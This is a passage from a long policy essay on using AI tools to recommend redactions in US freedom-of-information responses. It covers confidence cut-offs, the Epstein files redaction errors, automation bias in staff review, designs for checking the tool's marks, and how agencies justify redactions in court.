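| Tool's score | Passages | Exempt | Not exempt | With a cut-off of 0.5 | With a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
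| 0.9 | 800 | 720 | 80 | Redact | Redact |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | Release | Redact |
| 0.01 | 8,200 | 82 | 8,118 | Release | Release |
| **Needless redactions** | | | | **80** | **880** |
| **Exempt passages missed** | | | | **282** | **82** |

The difference comes entirely from the 1,000 passages that scored 0.2. Redacting them hides four public passages for every exempt one, which is worthwhile if a wrongful release is 19 times as serious as a wrongful redaction, but not if the two are equally serious. To catch the last 82 exempt passages, the agency would have to redact the entire file, hiding 99 public passages for each of those 82.

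This arithmetic works only if the scores are accurate, meaning that about one in five of the passages scored 0.2 is exempt. Staff can check this against the pages they redacted for the accuracy test. If only one in 50 is exempt, a cut-off of 0.05 would hide 49 public passages in that group for every exempt one it protects, which is too many even for an agency that considers a wrongful release 19 times worse than a wrongful redaction.

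A language model may have no numerical cut-off. An instruction such as "if in doubt, redact" has much the same effect as lowering one, but nobody has to state how much worse they think a wrongful release is than a needless redaction. An agency with a numerical cut-off can calculate this ratio from it. If the agency uses 0.05, it is treating one wrongful release as equal to 19 needless redactions, and it should be prepared to defend that ratio for the records in question.

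The ratio should also vary by exemption. Releasing Maria Ostrow's Social Security number could seriously harm her, while releasing the analyst's advice about Corvane might only embarrass the agency briefly. A tool that uses the same cut-off for both will either release too much personal information or withhold too much advice.

FOIA doesn't allow an agency to withhold text because of this formula. The agency must justify each redaction, and no judge would accept a 5 percent chance that a passage is exempt as a reason to withhold it, however terrible it would be to release the passage if it were exempt. Even when a passage clearly falls under an exemption, the agency usually must also meet the foreseeable harm standard.

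A low cut-off is easier to defend when it is used to choose which passages a person must review. In the example, the tool could recommend redacting the 800 high-scoring passages and present the 1,000 doubtful ones as questions, to be released unless an employee finds a ground for withholding them. If staff judged all 1,800 correctly, there would be no needless redactions and 82 misses. But if the tool blacked out each doubtful passage and left staff to undo it, a hurried employee could leave 800 needless redactions in place by doing nothing.

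### Both mistakes at once in the Epstein files

The Justice Department made both mistakes on a large scale when it published its files on Jeffrey Epstein, mostly in December 2025 and January 2026. The Epstein Files Transparency Act, not FOIA, governed these releases. According to the department's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), the act permits redactions on five grounds, including victims' privacy and active investigations. It forbids them for embarrassment, reputational harm or political sensitivity.

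A Wall Street Journal analysis carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima checked the full names of 47 victims and found 43 unredacted. Several appeared more than 100 times. After lawyers told a judge that the release had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims, the department withdrew several thousand documents and media files and blamed "technical or human error" (Associated Press (2026)). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The latest Epstein files are rife with uncensored photos and victims’ names* (2026) reports that bank account and Social Security numbers were visible. Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) reports that a victim's first name was sometimes visible in one document and her last name in another, so a reader could combine them.

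Republican and Democratic lawmakers who read the unredacted Epstein files told ABC News that the Justice Department had wrongly blacked out some portions (*Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names*, 2026). In November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticized the exposure of victims and also detailed claims that some redactions hid alleged co-conspirators. *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the example of an email in which Epstein mentioned a "torture video". The department had hidden the recipient, who was an Emirati businessman according to members of Congress who saw the original.

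A department official had said that any fully redacted names belonged to victims, some of whom later became participants (KTVZ). The businessman's redaction is hard to reconcile with that, although the protocol also told reviewers to remove email addresses, which might explain a missing recipient. In February the department defended its decisions in a six-page letter to Congress (Bloomberg, *DOJ Tells Lawmakers Epstein File Redactions Complied With Law*, 2026).

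A different cut-off could not have fixed this, because it would have reduced either over-redaction or missed redactions and increased the other. The department made many mistakes of both kinds, so its main fault was failing to tell exempt text from public text accurately and consistently. Some of the over-redaction was deliberate, though, because people had in effect set a very low cut-off for faces. The protocol, set out in a memo, told reviewers to cover the faces of all women except Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell and well-known public figures, because nobody could tell from a picture whether a woman was a victim.

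### Whether people or software made those redactions

The Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress, describes a manual review by more than 500 attorneys and other staff, after which 40 specialized attorneys checked a sample. The review protocol told attorneys to mark redactions themselves in a document review platform, which highlighted names from a confidential list of victims. It warned them that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and catch people who were not on the list, and that it did not work on images or Excel files. Polantz reported for CNN that the head of the criminal division told his team to reach 1,000 pages a day, which leaves about 29 seconds a page in an eight-hour day.

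*DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions* (Keough, 2025), published by a local news site in Worcester, Massachusetts, on December 24, 2025, contradicts this account. Several unnamed federal prosecutors told Keough that the department had searched nearly all the files with Veritone's software and a tool of its own. Keough also wrote that dozens of attorneys were checking "AI-powered redactions" for errors. The article appeared 11 days before the date on the protocol, so it may describe an earlier stage of the work. It is also a single report based on anonymous sources.

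More evidence came out in November 2026 in a lawsuit by the podcast host Katie Phang. A sworn declaration identified the review platform as Everlaw, which offers generative AI tools. Phang highlighted instructions for applying redactions in batches, but Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether reviewers used the AI features for the excerpts she discussed. She also pointed to a redaction of Epstein's email address, which reviewers were supposed to leave visible under the January protocol.

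Software without any AI could have produced one of the strangest redactions, a black box over the word "don't". The legal news site Above the Law guessed that someone had typed the word without its apostrophe, and that a program set to remove "Don" next to "T" had redacted it.

The evidence so far suggests that people made most of the redactions, using software that highlighted names and could apply a redaction to many documents at once. It does not show that AI chose what to black out. A judge ordered the department to produce its administrative record by December 1. That record could show more of the instructions reviewers received. The department's inspector general is also examining how the department redacted the files, in an audit announced in April (Lowe, 2026, in *Justice Department Epstein Files Compliance Audited by Watchdog*).

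Supporters of AI redaction can fairly cite the episode to show how badly a rushed manual review can go. A simple pattern search would have found most of the typed Social Security numbers. Neither that search nor an AI tool that processes one document at a time would have helped with a name split between two documents.

### Who gets the blame

Yildirim reports that David Cuillier, the researcher who estimated how many requests AI had helped write, told the Washington Post that AI in redaction could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". One reason to expect this is that officials have more to fear from releasing too much than from withholding too much. Someone harmed by a wrongful release can complain, but a requester may never learn that a redaction was unnecessary.

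Recent firings have probably strengthened the fear. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* reports that two FOIA employees at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lost their jobs for releasing a declassified memo, which showed that intelligence agencies disagreed with the administration's claims about gang activity in Venezuela. An official at the office denied any political pressure and said the release had not followed the usual procedure.

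In the formula, an official's fear of blame acts like an increase in C(under). If the public considered a wrongful release three times as bad as a needless redaction, the cut-off would be 0.25. An official who expects 19 times as much blame for a wrongful release as for a needless redaction would prefer 0.05. In the invented file, that lower cut-off alone would hide 800 more passages that should be public.

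Officials are sometimes punished for secrecy. The Associated Press reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi's handling of the Epstein files contributed to her firing in April. But the Epstein files drew far more public attention than an ordinary FOIA request does. Candidates and their allies ran more than 350 different ads mentioning Epstein before the midterm elections.

The tool's recommendations would still depend on people who can be fired, because people write its instructions and supply its facts. Supporters can reply that software would apply the same instructions to a memo that embarrasses a cabinet secretary as to one about parking, while a frightened employee might not. But the facts it receives could be false. At least three employees of Customs and Border Protection's FOIA office, including its director, were fired after one of them objected to labeling finished assessments as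 drafts, according to Wired reporting cited by NOTUS. The label would have let the agency claim an exemption. The agency is now acquiring Google's tool, and a tool that received those assessments with the false label would probably recommend withholding them.

### One instruction for every request

Today an agency that wants to withhold more has to persuade its reviewers one by one, and some will object or quietly carry on as before. With a shared tool, one person could change the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.05 in an afternoon. Needless recommendations would rise elevenfold in the invented file and in every similar file the agency processed afterward. Staff would still review the recommendations, but they might not know the cut-off had changed.

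Human reviewers working separately are inconsistent, which is unfair in its own way. In its letter, the Justice Department conceded that inconsistencies in the Epstein files were inevitable with so many documents and reviewers. Above the Law, citing NPR, reports that the same PowerPoint presentation appears six times with different redactions each time. The department also added and removed names from its list of victims during the review, but applied the removals only to pages reviewed afterward. A tool could have applied the corrected list to every earlier page, and an agency that had set the tool's cut-off too low could correct that mistake across all the earlier pages too.

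Consistency, however, makes needless redactions harder for requesters to discover, because they often find them by comparing two copies of the same record. *‘Redact’ resurfaces with the Epstein files* (Kaur, 2025) notes that the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has documented the government blacking out different parts of the same files at different times. President Trump's name was hidden in one copy of an Epstein document and visible in another. If a tool wrongly hid the same sentence in every copy, nobody outside the agency would have a different version to compare.

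### A setting that outsiders cannot see

A requester who receives a page with "(b)(5)" beside a black box can't tell whether the tool's confidence score for that redaction was 95 percent or 6 percent, or whether someone lowered the cut-off the week before. A reporter who gets more redactions than last year can't check whether the cause is the new software, a new employee or a more sensitive subject.

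But an agency can save a tool's cut-off or instructions with the date and the name of whoever changed them, while nobody can inspect the cut-off an employee uses. An auditor could run the same pages under the old and new settings and count the extra redactions. An employee who withholds more when tired leaves no record of the change. If agencies keep these logs and let outsiders examine them, AI could make redaction easier to scrutinize than it is now.

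Agencies can publish redaction instructions, as the Justice Department did with its Epstein protocol, which is how the public knows that Epstein's email address should have stayed visible. They may resist doing the same for a redaction tool. A supplier could call its prompts a trade secret, and a law enforcement agency could argue that publishing them would reveal what it considers sensitive. Howard, who served on the FOIA Advisory Committee, argues in *AI and FOIA* that government code should be subject to FOIA, and that agencies should publish audits of results wherever they can't make the model public. Howard sees promise in AI for faster responses but calls it "a historic mistake" to cut FOIA staff and hope that AI makes up the difference.

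The argument that the tool will increase secrecy therefore depends heavily on whether agencies disclose their settings. If they do, outsiders can find a bad setting and press the agency to fix it, so being able to change how every request is handled at once is mostly an advantage. Cuillier's warning seems justified if agencies don't disclose them, even if nobody there intends to hide anything.

### Speed and publishing before anyone asks

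Slow and expensive processing also keeps records secret. In the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency* (2026), Michael Reitz of the Mackinac Center, a Michigan policy group, recalls that the state police once quoted his organization $6.8 million to process a request about homeland security grants, so it dropped the request. A school district in Georgia tried to charge a journalist nearly $3,000 for 80,000 pages after staff had spent 113 hours redacting the names of children and librarians. Both cases involve state and local government, not FOIA, but software is good at finding names, and Reitz argues that AI could do it for pennies. He accepts that AI could expose sensitive information by accident, but points out that people already make the same mistake.

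HHS goes further and says its pilot will help it release records "rapidly and proactively", and its new website is a first step toward that. A patient or small-town reporter who would never file a FOIA request could find something useful there within minutes.

The department also decides what goes on the site, so it could publish thousands of routine contracts and still withhold a memo that someone would have requested. Publishing records in advance makes a government more open only if the agency also answers requests for records it would rather not publish.

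### How much agencies withhold now

The Justice Department's figures for fiscal 2025 provide a baseline from before most of these tools were in use. Agencies released records in full for 18.9 percent of the requests that reached a decision about exemptions. That was about 9.5 percent of all the requests they processed, because nearly half never reached such a decision.

Confusing these two percentages could make secrecy appear to suddenly double or halve. Reitz cites figures from Cuillier showing that the share of requests granted in full fell from 38 percent in 2010 to 12 percent in 2024. Those are probably shares of all processed requests, in which case the comparable figure for 2025 is 9.5 percent. Most of the decline came before agencies had AI redaction tools, so a further fall in 2027 would not by itself show that the tools caused it.

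Counts of full and partial releases are also too crude to show much of what AI might do. A 500-page file counts as a partial release whether the agency removes one phone number or 499 pages. About three quarters of reviewed requests already end in partial release, and a tool could double the redactions in all of them without changing that share. But a tool that was better at finding home addresses could turn many full releases into partial ones while withholding almost nothing of interest.

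### What to measure

An agency could learn much more by randomly assigning similar requests to staff with the tool and staff without it. Comparing results with the previous year's would be less reliable, because the requests and the staff also change. The table lists what each side should expect to find.

| Measurement | If the tool increases secrecy | If the tool's supporters are right |
|---|---|---|
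| Share of text withheld under each exemption | Higher with the tool | The same or lower |
| Needless redactions, judged by lawyers who don't know which group a page came from | More | The same or fewer |
| People whom a reader can still identify | No fewer | Fewer |
| Appeals that win the release of more text | A larger share | The same share or smaller |
| Days from request to release | Little change | Far fewer |
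| Logged changes to the cut-off or instructions | Mostly toward withholding | In both directions, with published reasons |

The share of text withheld would also rise if the tool found exempt passages that staff used to miss, so a rise is evidence of secrecy only if needless redactions rise too. The appeals figure is slow and covers only requesters who appeal, but agencies already record the outcomes.

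The results could also support both sides. Suppose an office used to release 1,000 pages a month with 10 percent of the text blacked out, and with a tool it releases 1,430 pages with 20 percent blacked out. The public now gets the equivalent of 1,144 readable pages a month instead of 900, and gets them sooner, but each requester receives less of what they asked for. Most requesters would welcome the change if the extra redactions are phone numbers, but a reporter might prefer to wait longer for less redacted records if the tool is blacking out the reasons for decisions.

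## Review of the recommendations by staff

An employee must accept or reject each recommended redaction, whatever cut-off the agency chooses. Yildirim warns that staff may miss the software's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgment. How well they catch those mistakes depends on how much time they have and how the agency organizes the review.

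### What the reviewer has to do

Suppose that in the email about Corvane, the tool has marked Maria Ostrow's name, her Social Security number and Helen Brandt's name under Exemption 6. It has also marked everything from "We had 230 similar complaints" to the end under Exemption 5.

The reviewer first reads the whole email to see who the people are, then rejects the mark on Brandt. Before accepting Exemption 5 for the recommendation to drop Corvane, the reviewer may have to call the director's office to find out whether anyone has since adopted that recommendation as the agency's reasoning. The reviewer then has to name a specific harm that release would do now, or remove the mark. The mark is also too wide, so the reviewer shrinks it to cover only the advice.

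The reviewer also has to search the unmarked text, where the tool has left Ostrow's former occupation and the $412 price.

### How long a full check takes

In one test, HHS's system processed 44,811 pages in a little over 19 hours. An employee who checked 60 pages an hour would need about 747 hours, or 93 eight-hour days, to go through them.

Sixty pages an hour is only an illustration, but it's close to a speed measured in one experiment. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, timed people looking for sensitive material in British government documents. The reviewers averaged 151 words a minute without help and 260 with help from a mediocre classifier. At 250 words a page, those speeds come to 36 and 62 pages an hour.

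At 36 pages an hour, reviewing the HHS pages without software would take about 1,240 hours. A tool that cut this to 747 hours would save 40 percent of that time. This would be a big help to a short-staffed office, but a much smaller saving than a comparison of 1,240 hours with the software's 19 would suggest.

A minute is also not much time to review a heavily marked page. In HHS's other test, the system made more than 11 redactions per page, so a reviewer working at that speed would have about five seconds for each and no time to read the rest of the text. Five seconds is enough to confirm a Social Security number but not to find out whether the director has made a decision.

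Staff could check only the marks and skip the unmarked text. On that set, spending five seconds on each of the 148,813 redactions would take 207 hours, compared with 218 hours to read all 13,089 pages at 60 pages an hour. Checking only the marks saves much more time on records with few marks, but it also leaves the most text unread in those records.

### Accepting needless redactions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias: acting on a system's wrong advice, and overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. Reviewers who accept a wrong redaction withhold text that should be public, and they may expose a witness if they overlook a redaction the system missed.

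*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people handle wrong suggestions. The researchers wrote suggestions with planted errors and had 2,784 people check them, presenting them as emissions figures that an AI had taken from tables in company reports. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors when the figure had a wrong digit, about 77 percent when it came from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent when they had to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

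A needless redaction of Brandt's name is more like an error about the rules than a wrong digit, because the tool has correctly found a person's name and the reviewer has to know how the law treats officials to see the mistake. FOIA staff know their rules better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so they would probably catch more than 31 percent, but would probably still find a legal mistake harder to spot than a box around the wrong word.

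Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Participants who had to enter the correct figure with each rejection rejected fewer suggestions. They let more errors through but also overruled fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. If a redaction tool lets staff accept a proposed redaction with one click but makes them type an explanation to reject it, busy employees will probably withhold more.

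Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Skeptical participants caught more of the errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

AI recommendations can still make human review more accurate and faster overall. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 66 law students reviewed court files from cases where a company was trying to collect a debt and the defendant had not responded. Each student checked 12 files against seven legal requirements. The files averaged about 55 pages, and students had up to 10 minutes for each. One group also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the original pages. That group was about 94 percent accurate, 5.3 percentage points higher than the students without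 recommendations, and worked 26 percent faster.

The students corrected most of the AI's mistakes, but they also followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. Worledge and colleagues chose quotations because earlier research had found that people rely more on wrong answers when given free-form explanations and less when given evidence they can check. A redaction tool could similarly link its claim that a decision is still open to the line in the file that shows it, so that the reviewer could check that line in seconds.

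For personal identifiers, the trade-off is small. *Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning for Deidentifying Free-Text Data* compared how well people marked identifiers in medical notes with and without software marking them first. With the software, the share of identifiers that people missed fell from 2.4 to 1.1 percent, while the share of marks that were wrong rose from 0.15 to 0.42 percent. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* found that marks made by software first helped people work faster with little change in quality, but warned that a poor tool could reduce it. Neither test required anyone to weigh privacy against the public interest, as Exemption 6 does.

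### Overlooking what the tool missed

The law students' software gave an answer on every requirement, so they had to consider each one. FOIA reviewers lack that advantage, because a redaction tool doesn't prompt them to consider the sentences it leaves unmarked.

An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons work for the US government, more closely resembled staff review of AI-recommended redactions. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) had 14 people judge whether paragraph-length excerpts about a weapon system were classified. When software wrongly labeled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and showed the terms it had supposedly relied on, accuracy fell 25 percent below the level without software. A wrong label with no explanation caused no significant drop.

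The experiment was small, and a follow-up with seven people and full-length documents found no clear harm from wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions in the follow-up cut review time for classified documents by 42 percent. But people who accepted a wrong "unclassified" label were more confident than people who correctly overruled the software. A supervisor who asks reviewers how sure they are may therefore learn little about what they missed.

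Stites and colleagues also cite research showing that people tend to overlook things that rarely appear. Reviewers may therefore get worse at catching the tool's misses as it improves. If one page in 500 contains a miss, an employee who reads 480 pages a day will come across about one a day and may stop expecting any.

The experiment by McDonald and colleagues is the closest to FOIA work. Its eight participants had a background in politics or international relations and were familiar with Britain's freedom of information law. Each reviewed three batches of 20 documents, with five sensitive documents in each batch. The simulated mediocre classifier caught three of those five and wrongly flagged three of the other 15.

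| Help from software | Sensitive documents people found | Other documents people correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 68% |
| Mediocre classifier | 57.5% | 80% |
| Perfect classifier | 85% | 77% |

People working without a classifier missed two thirds of the sensitive documents, so full human review does not guarantee safety. Even the mediocre classifier helped them a great deal. But that classifier on its own would have found 60 percent of the sensitive documents and cleared 80 percent of the others, about the same as the people checking it, who made about as many new mistakes as they corrected.

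Professional reviewers may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker, or absent, when experts did their normal work. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the result and were paid to finish quickly. FOIA staff are experts doing their own jobs, but backlogs also give them a reason to work fast. An agency piloting a tool could now study how FOIA reviewers work with such software, as Baron and colleagues wanted to do in 2020.

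### Ways to organize the check

The table gives estimates of staff time for five designs, using HHS's set of 13,089 pages. The estimates are based on the assumption that staff review 60 pages an hour when they can see the tool's marks and 36 when they can't.

| Design | What staff do | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Every page | Read all the text and check every mark | 218 hours |
| Risk-based sampling | Read all of the most sensitive fifth and a random tenth of the rest | 61 hours |
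| Deciding first | Mark each page before seeing the tool's marks, then compare | About 360 hours, plus the comparison |
| Written reasons | Explain each acceptance and each rejection, at 20 seconds apiece | About 830 hours on top of the review |
| Planted errors | Review pages to which a supervisor has added known mistakes | A few hours on top of the review |

Staff need to read every page to have a chance of catching every redaction the AI missed before the records are released. Reading every page makes sense for a file on informants, or for records that will go straight onto a public website.

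With risk-based sampling, staff do most of their checking where a mistake would do the most harm. Marshall's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also sorts FOIA tasks by risk. In the example, staff would read a random 1,047 of the 10,471 less sensitive pages. If they found no misses, up to about 30 of the 10,471 pages could still contain one, by the rule of three. But someone has to judge the risk before reading the pages, and a folder of office leases might contain a harassment complaint. The random sample is partly meant to catch such surprises.

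Hiding the tool's marks at first keeps them from influencing the reviewer's own judgment. In an experiment with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found that a suggested number influenced estimates more when people saw it before the relevant information than when they saw it afterward. People in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) followed a similar order when judging whether an AI assistant's responses leaked sensitive information. They had to record and explain a judgment before seeing an AI's comparison of the responses, and could then revise their answer.

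People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can also be too reluctant to change their answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people from the US Military Academy and members of the general public, who gave an initial answer and then saw an AI's advice. One group switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 9.0 percent of cases, and the other in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than this. A reviewer who has already decided that a paragraph is public might therefore dismiss a good reason to withhold it. Deciding first also gives up most of the time savings, so it suits difficult passages of advice in the records much better than phone numbers.

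Beck and colleagues found an incentive to accept marks, which an agency could remove by requiring a reason for accepting a mark as well as for rejecting it. Reviewers could not realistically write 148,813 reasons, but they could write one for all mentions of the same patient and save separate reasons for advice and business information. A useful reason includes a fact, such as "the director had not decided as of June 3", not just the word "deliberative". An agency could use a language model to flag vague explanations, as *PrivacyAlign* did. But written reasons do not guarantee careful review. McDonald's participants also had to comment on every decision, and they still did no better than the mediocre classifier.

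A supervisor can estimate how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch by planting errors in a file. Suppose the supervisor adds 50 needless redactions to the AI's recommendations and removes 50 correct ones. If the reviewers reject 40 of the needless redactions and restore 25 of the removed ones, their catch rates are 80 and 50 percent. If they also find 30 redactions that the AI missed, the AI probably missed about 60 in total, and about 30 are still unmarked. The supervisor could then order a second reading.

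This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are all obvious, like a box over a page number, the estimate will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. The supervisor also needs a list of every planted error, so that none ends up in the released file. Planting errors may also keep reviewers more alert, because they come across errors more often.

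### Whether people should keep checking every request

OGIS, the federal FOIA ombudsman, urges agencies to explore AI and machine learning because they could shorten response times, but writes that they "are not a substitute for a FOIA professional's judgment" on exemptions and foreseeable harm. The main reason to agree is that an employee can look for facts outside the record, for instance by asking the program office whether a proposal is still under discussion, and can question an answer that seems too convenient.

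Baron and Wilczek predict that over the coming decades, agencies that still have people review every request will look "increasingly archaic". Software would make most individual decisions, while people validated and audited the whole process in what the two call a "meta" loop.

Baron and Wilczek's strongest reason is the volume of records. The National Archives holds 634 million White House emails and has opened less than 1 percent of them, largely because archivists review them manually. In one lawsuit, the Food and Drug Administration argued that it needed 55 years to process a single request. Checking every page protects privacy, but it defeats the purpose of the law if nobody will live long enough to read the records. Baron and Wilczek also argue that human review is a "black box" too, since requesters often get poor explanations for redactions.

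They add that courts have rarely needed hearings on the algorithms lawyers use to find relevant documents. This is weaker support for automated redaction, because finding a document is a different task from deciding which parts of it the public may see.

Baron and Wilczek agree with the other side that no current software is good enough to remove the need for human quality control. But Baron's view seems to have shifted since 2020, when he and other colleagues wrote that automation should always be part of "a human-centered review process".

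Busy reviewers can also approve nearly everything. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles, where court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. A FOIA office that gives its staff five seconds per redaction could similarly approve nearly every recommendation, including faulty ones, and still truthfully report that a person approved each redaction.

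How much individual checking a passage needs depends on the exemption. For Social Security numbers, auditing a random sample is already reasonable if the tool has done well on the agency's own records. For names, the software could list everyone whose name it removed, and an employee could decide once for each person in a file whether to withhold the name, as long as the person plays the same role throughout. That could replace thousands of decisions about individual redactions with a few hundred about people. Someone would still have to look for details that identify a person indirectly.

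Staff should still check every redaction the AI recommends for advice under Exemption 5. In Larooij and Graus's tests, the prompt caught 80 percent of deliberative sentences, but nearly half the sentences it marked were not deliberative. Auditing a sample would reveal that error rate but would not correct wrong redactions outside the sample. Stronger models may do much better, and an agency can test whether they do. Judgments about foreseeable harm are further from being automated because researchers have no agreed answers to test against.

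An agency could therefore move one kind of passage at a time from individual review to auditing, starting with Social Security numbers. If random samples later showed more misses, it could return that kind of passage to individual review.

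## Justifying a redaction, and contesting one

Once staff approve a redaction, the agency must be able to justify it, whether or not software proposed it. The agency explains its reasons briefly in a letter to the requester, and in much more detail if the requester sues.

### What the agency has to write

The requester first receives a decision letter and records with an exemption code at each redaction. In a letter signed by Bullard (2026), the State Department used sentences that could appear in almost any decision letter, telling the requester that it had marked the exemptions on the record, considered the foreseeable harm standard "where applicable", and released all the non-exempt text it could reasonably separate.

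The Justice Department's guidelines ask agencies to confirm in their letters that they considered foreseeable harm. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, reports that it does so (*2025 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report*, 2026). But a template can add the confirmation to every letter, so it is weak evidence that anyone thought about a particular passage.

In court, the agency files a declaration, which an official signs under penalty of perjury. The official describes how staff searched for the records, how they reviewed them and why they withheld what they did. The Vaughn index usually comes with it. Here are two invented index entries for the advice about Corvane:

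> Page 14, email, (b)(5): deliberative material.

> On page 14, the agency redacted one sentence from an analyst's email to the director under (b)(5). The sentence recommends a change of supplier. The director had not decided as of June 3. Release now would expose the analyst to pressure from the supplier and make staff reluctant to criticize suppliers in writing. The agency has released the number of complaints and the contract's expiry date.

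The first entry adds almost nothing to the code on the page. The second contains facts that a judge can check and the requester can dispute, for instance by producing a press release that announced the director's decision in May.

Entries like the second take time to write. At two minutes each, entries for the 148,813 redactions in HHS's test would take about 4,960 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. Agencies can group similar redactions, and courts sometimes let them index a representative sample of a very large file. The D.C. Circuit accepted sampling in *Bonner v. Department of State* (1991), but it also wanted to know why the department had later released some of the sampled material, because mistakes in the sample could point to mistakes in the rest.

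A language model could draft the entries. Baron suggests in *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future* that generative AI might give requesters better explanations of what an agency withheld. That would be a real improvement on "deliberative material", as long as someone confirms that the director hadn't decided by June 3.

The judge also has to rule on segregability, which is whether the exempt text can be separated from the rest. An agency can withhold a sentence that no exemption covers only if it is too intertwined with exempt text to separate sensibly, as in a paragraph where every fact would reveal exempt advice.

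### How judges review the explanation

Most of these disputes end in summary judgment, where the judge decides on the written evidence without a trial. According to the Department of Justice's guide, an agency can win on its declarations alone if they are specific, reasonably detailed and factual, and if there is no contradictory evidence or sign of bad faith. Courts presume the declarations are made in good faith, and the D.C. Circuit has held that a requester can't overcome this presumption with "purely speculative" claims.

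A requester who argues only that AI makes mistakes would therefore probably lose. Two copies of the same email with different redactions would be much better evidence, because at least one of the redactions needs explaining.

Ryan Mulvey, a co-chair of the FOIA Advisory Committee's subcommittee on statutory reform, thinks judges trust agencies too much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Restoring Judicial Review Under the Freedom of Information Act*, he accepts that judges mostly decide legal questions afresh, as the statute requires, but says they often rely on an "uncritical review of agency declarations", with little testing by the requester. Requesters can't do much to test those declarations without seeing the withheld text. In a draft for the advisory committee, Cuillier, Kwoka and Mulvey (2026) write that judges are especially deferential in cases about national security and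 law enforcement.

Agencies do lose, though. In March 2026 a federal judge in New York rejected every argument that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection had made for withholding data on immigration enforcement, according to TRAC (2026), the research organization that sued them. But in May a judge in Washington let both agencies and Homeland Security withhold some deliberative material about searches of electronic devices at the border (Law360's *DHS Can Withhold Some Border Search Records, Judge Says* (2026)).

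No court appears to have ruled yet on a FOIA redaction that AI recommended. *Stevens v. HHS*, a suit in Illinois against HHS, Customs and Border Protection and other agencies, offers only limited guidance. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* lists a May 2026 ruling in which the judge denied summary judgment to both sides, so neither had yet shown that it should win without a trial. In an earlier ruling, summarized in the department's *Stevens v. HHS* (2024), the court considered objections to the border agency's declarations and then whether its searches were adequate. The case shows that a judge may find both sides' evidence insufficient, but the New York case better illustrates how a court tests reasons for withholding.

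### What an official can truthfully swear to

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 redactions in a file. Staff check a random 300 of them, find no needless ones and release the records. The requester then sues.

An official can truthfully describe the tool, its instructions and how staff chose the sample. By the rule of three, the official can also say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the redactions, or 100, are needless. But the official can't swear that staff reviewed every redaction, or make the statement agencies often make to courts, that staff went through the records line by line and found nothing more to release.

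The 1 percent limit also doesn't justify any particular redaction. If the requester disputes 40 passages, all 40 could be among the 100 bad ones, especially if the requester chose them because they looked suspicious. The obvious remedy is to have an employee who knows the case read all 40 before the official signs the declaration, which can then describe that review and give a reason for each passage. The sample in *Bonner* was a way of presenting the agency's decisions to the court, but in this example the sample was also the only check people had made on the tool's work.

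A second review would add little work, because few requests reach court. But it would come late, and requesters who didn't sue would never get it. Employees who know their agency is defending a lawsuit may also look harder for reasons to keep a redaction than to drop it.

The official who signs the declaration doesn't have to read every page personally, since courts accept declarations based on what staff report. This practice relies on someone having read the passage and formed a view. If a model wrote the reason for a redaction and nobody checked it, the official would be swearing to an explanation that no person had considered.

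The declaration is easier to write if staff approve every mark, but the tool's log could still undermine it. If the log shows that an analyst accepted 400 redactions in half an hour, or one every four and a half seconds, the requester can use it to dispute a claim of careful review. A log showing that the analyst spent ten minutes on the Corvane advice and called the director's office would support the agency.

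It is unsettled how far the presumption of good faith should help an agency that relies on AI to recommend redactions. An honest official can unknowingly repeat a tool's mistake, so the official's honesty does little to guarantee that a redaction is justified. Agencies can reply that officials have long relied on software to search for records, and that judges ask for a detailed account of the method, not proof that the software is perfect. A sensible judge might presume that the official described the process honestly but still require evidence that a person had checked the reasons for the redactions.

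### An index in which everything is withheld

A requester who sues may still not get the most important records. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for records about the White House's "voluntary" framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. It sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other parts of the government on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the government still refused to produce key documents.

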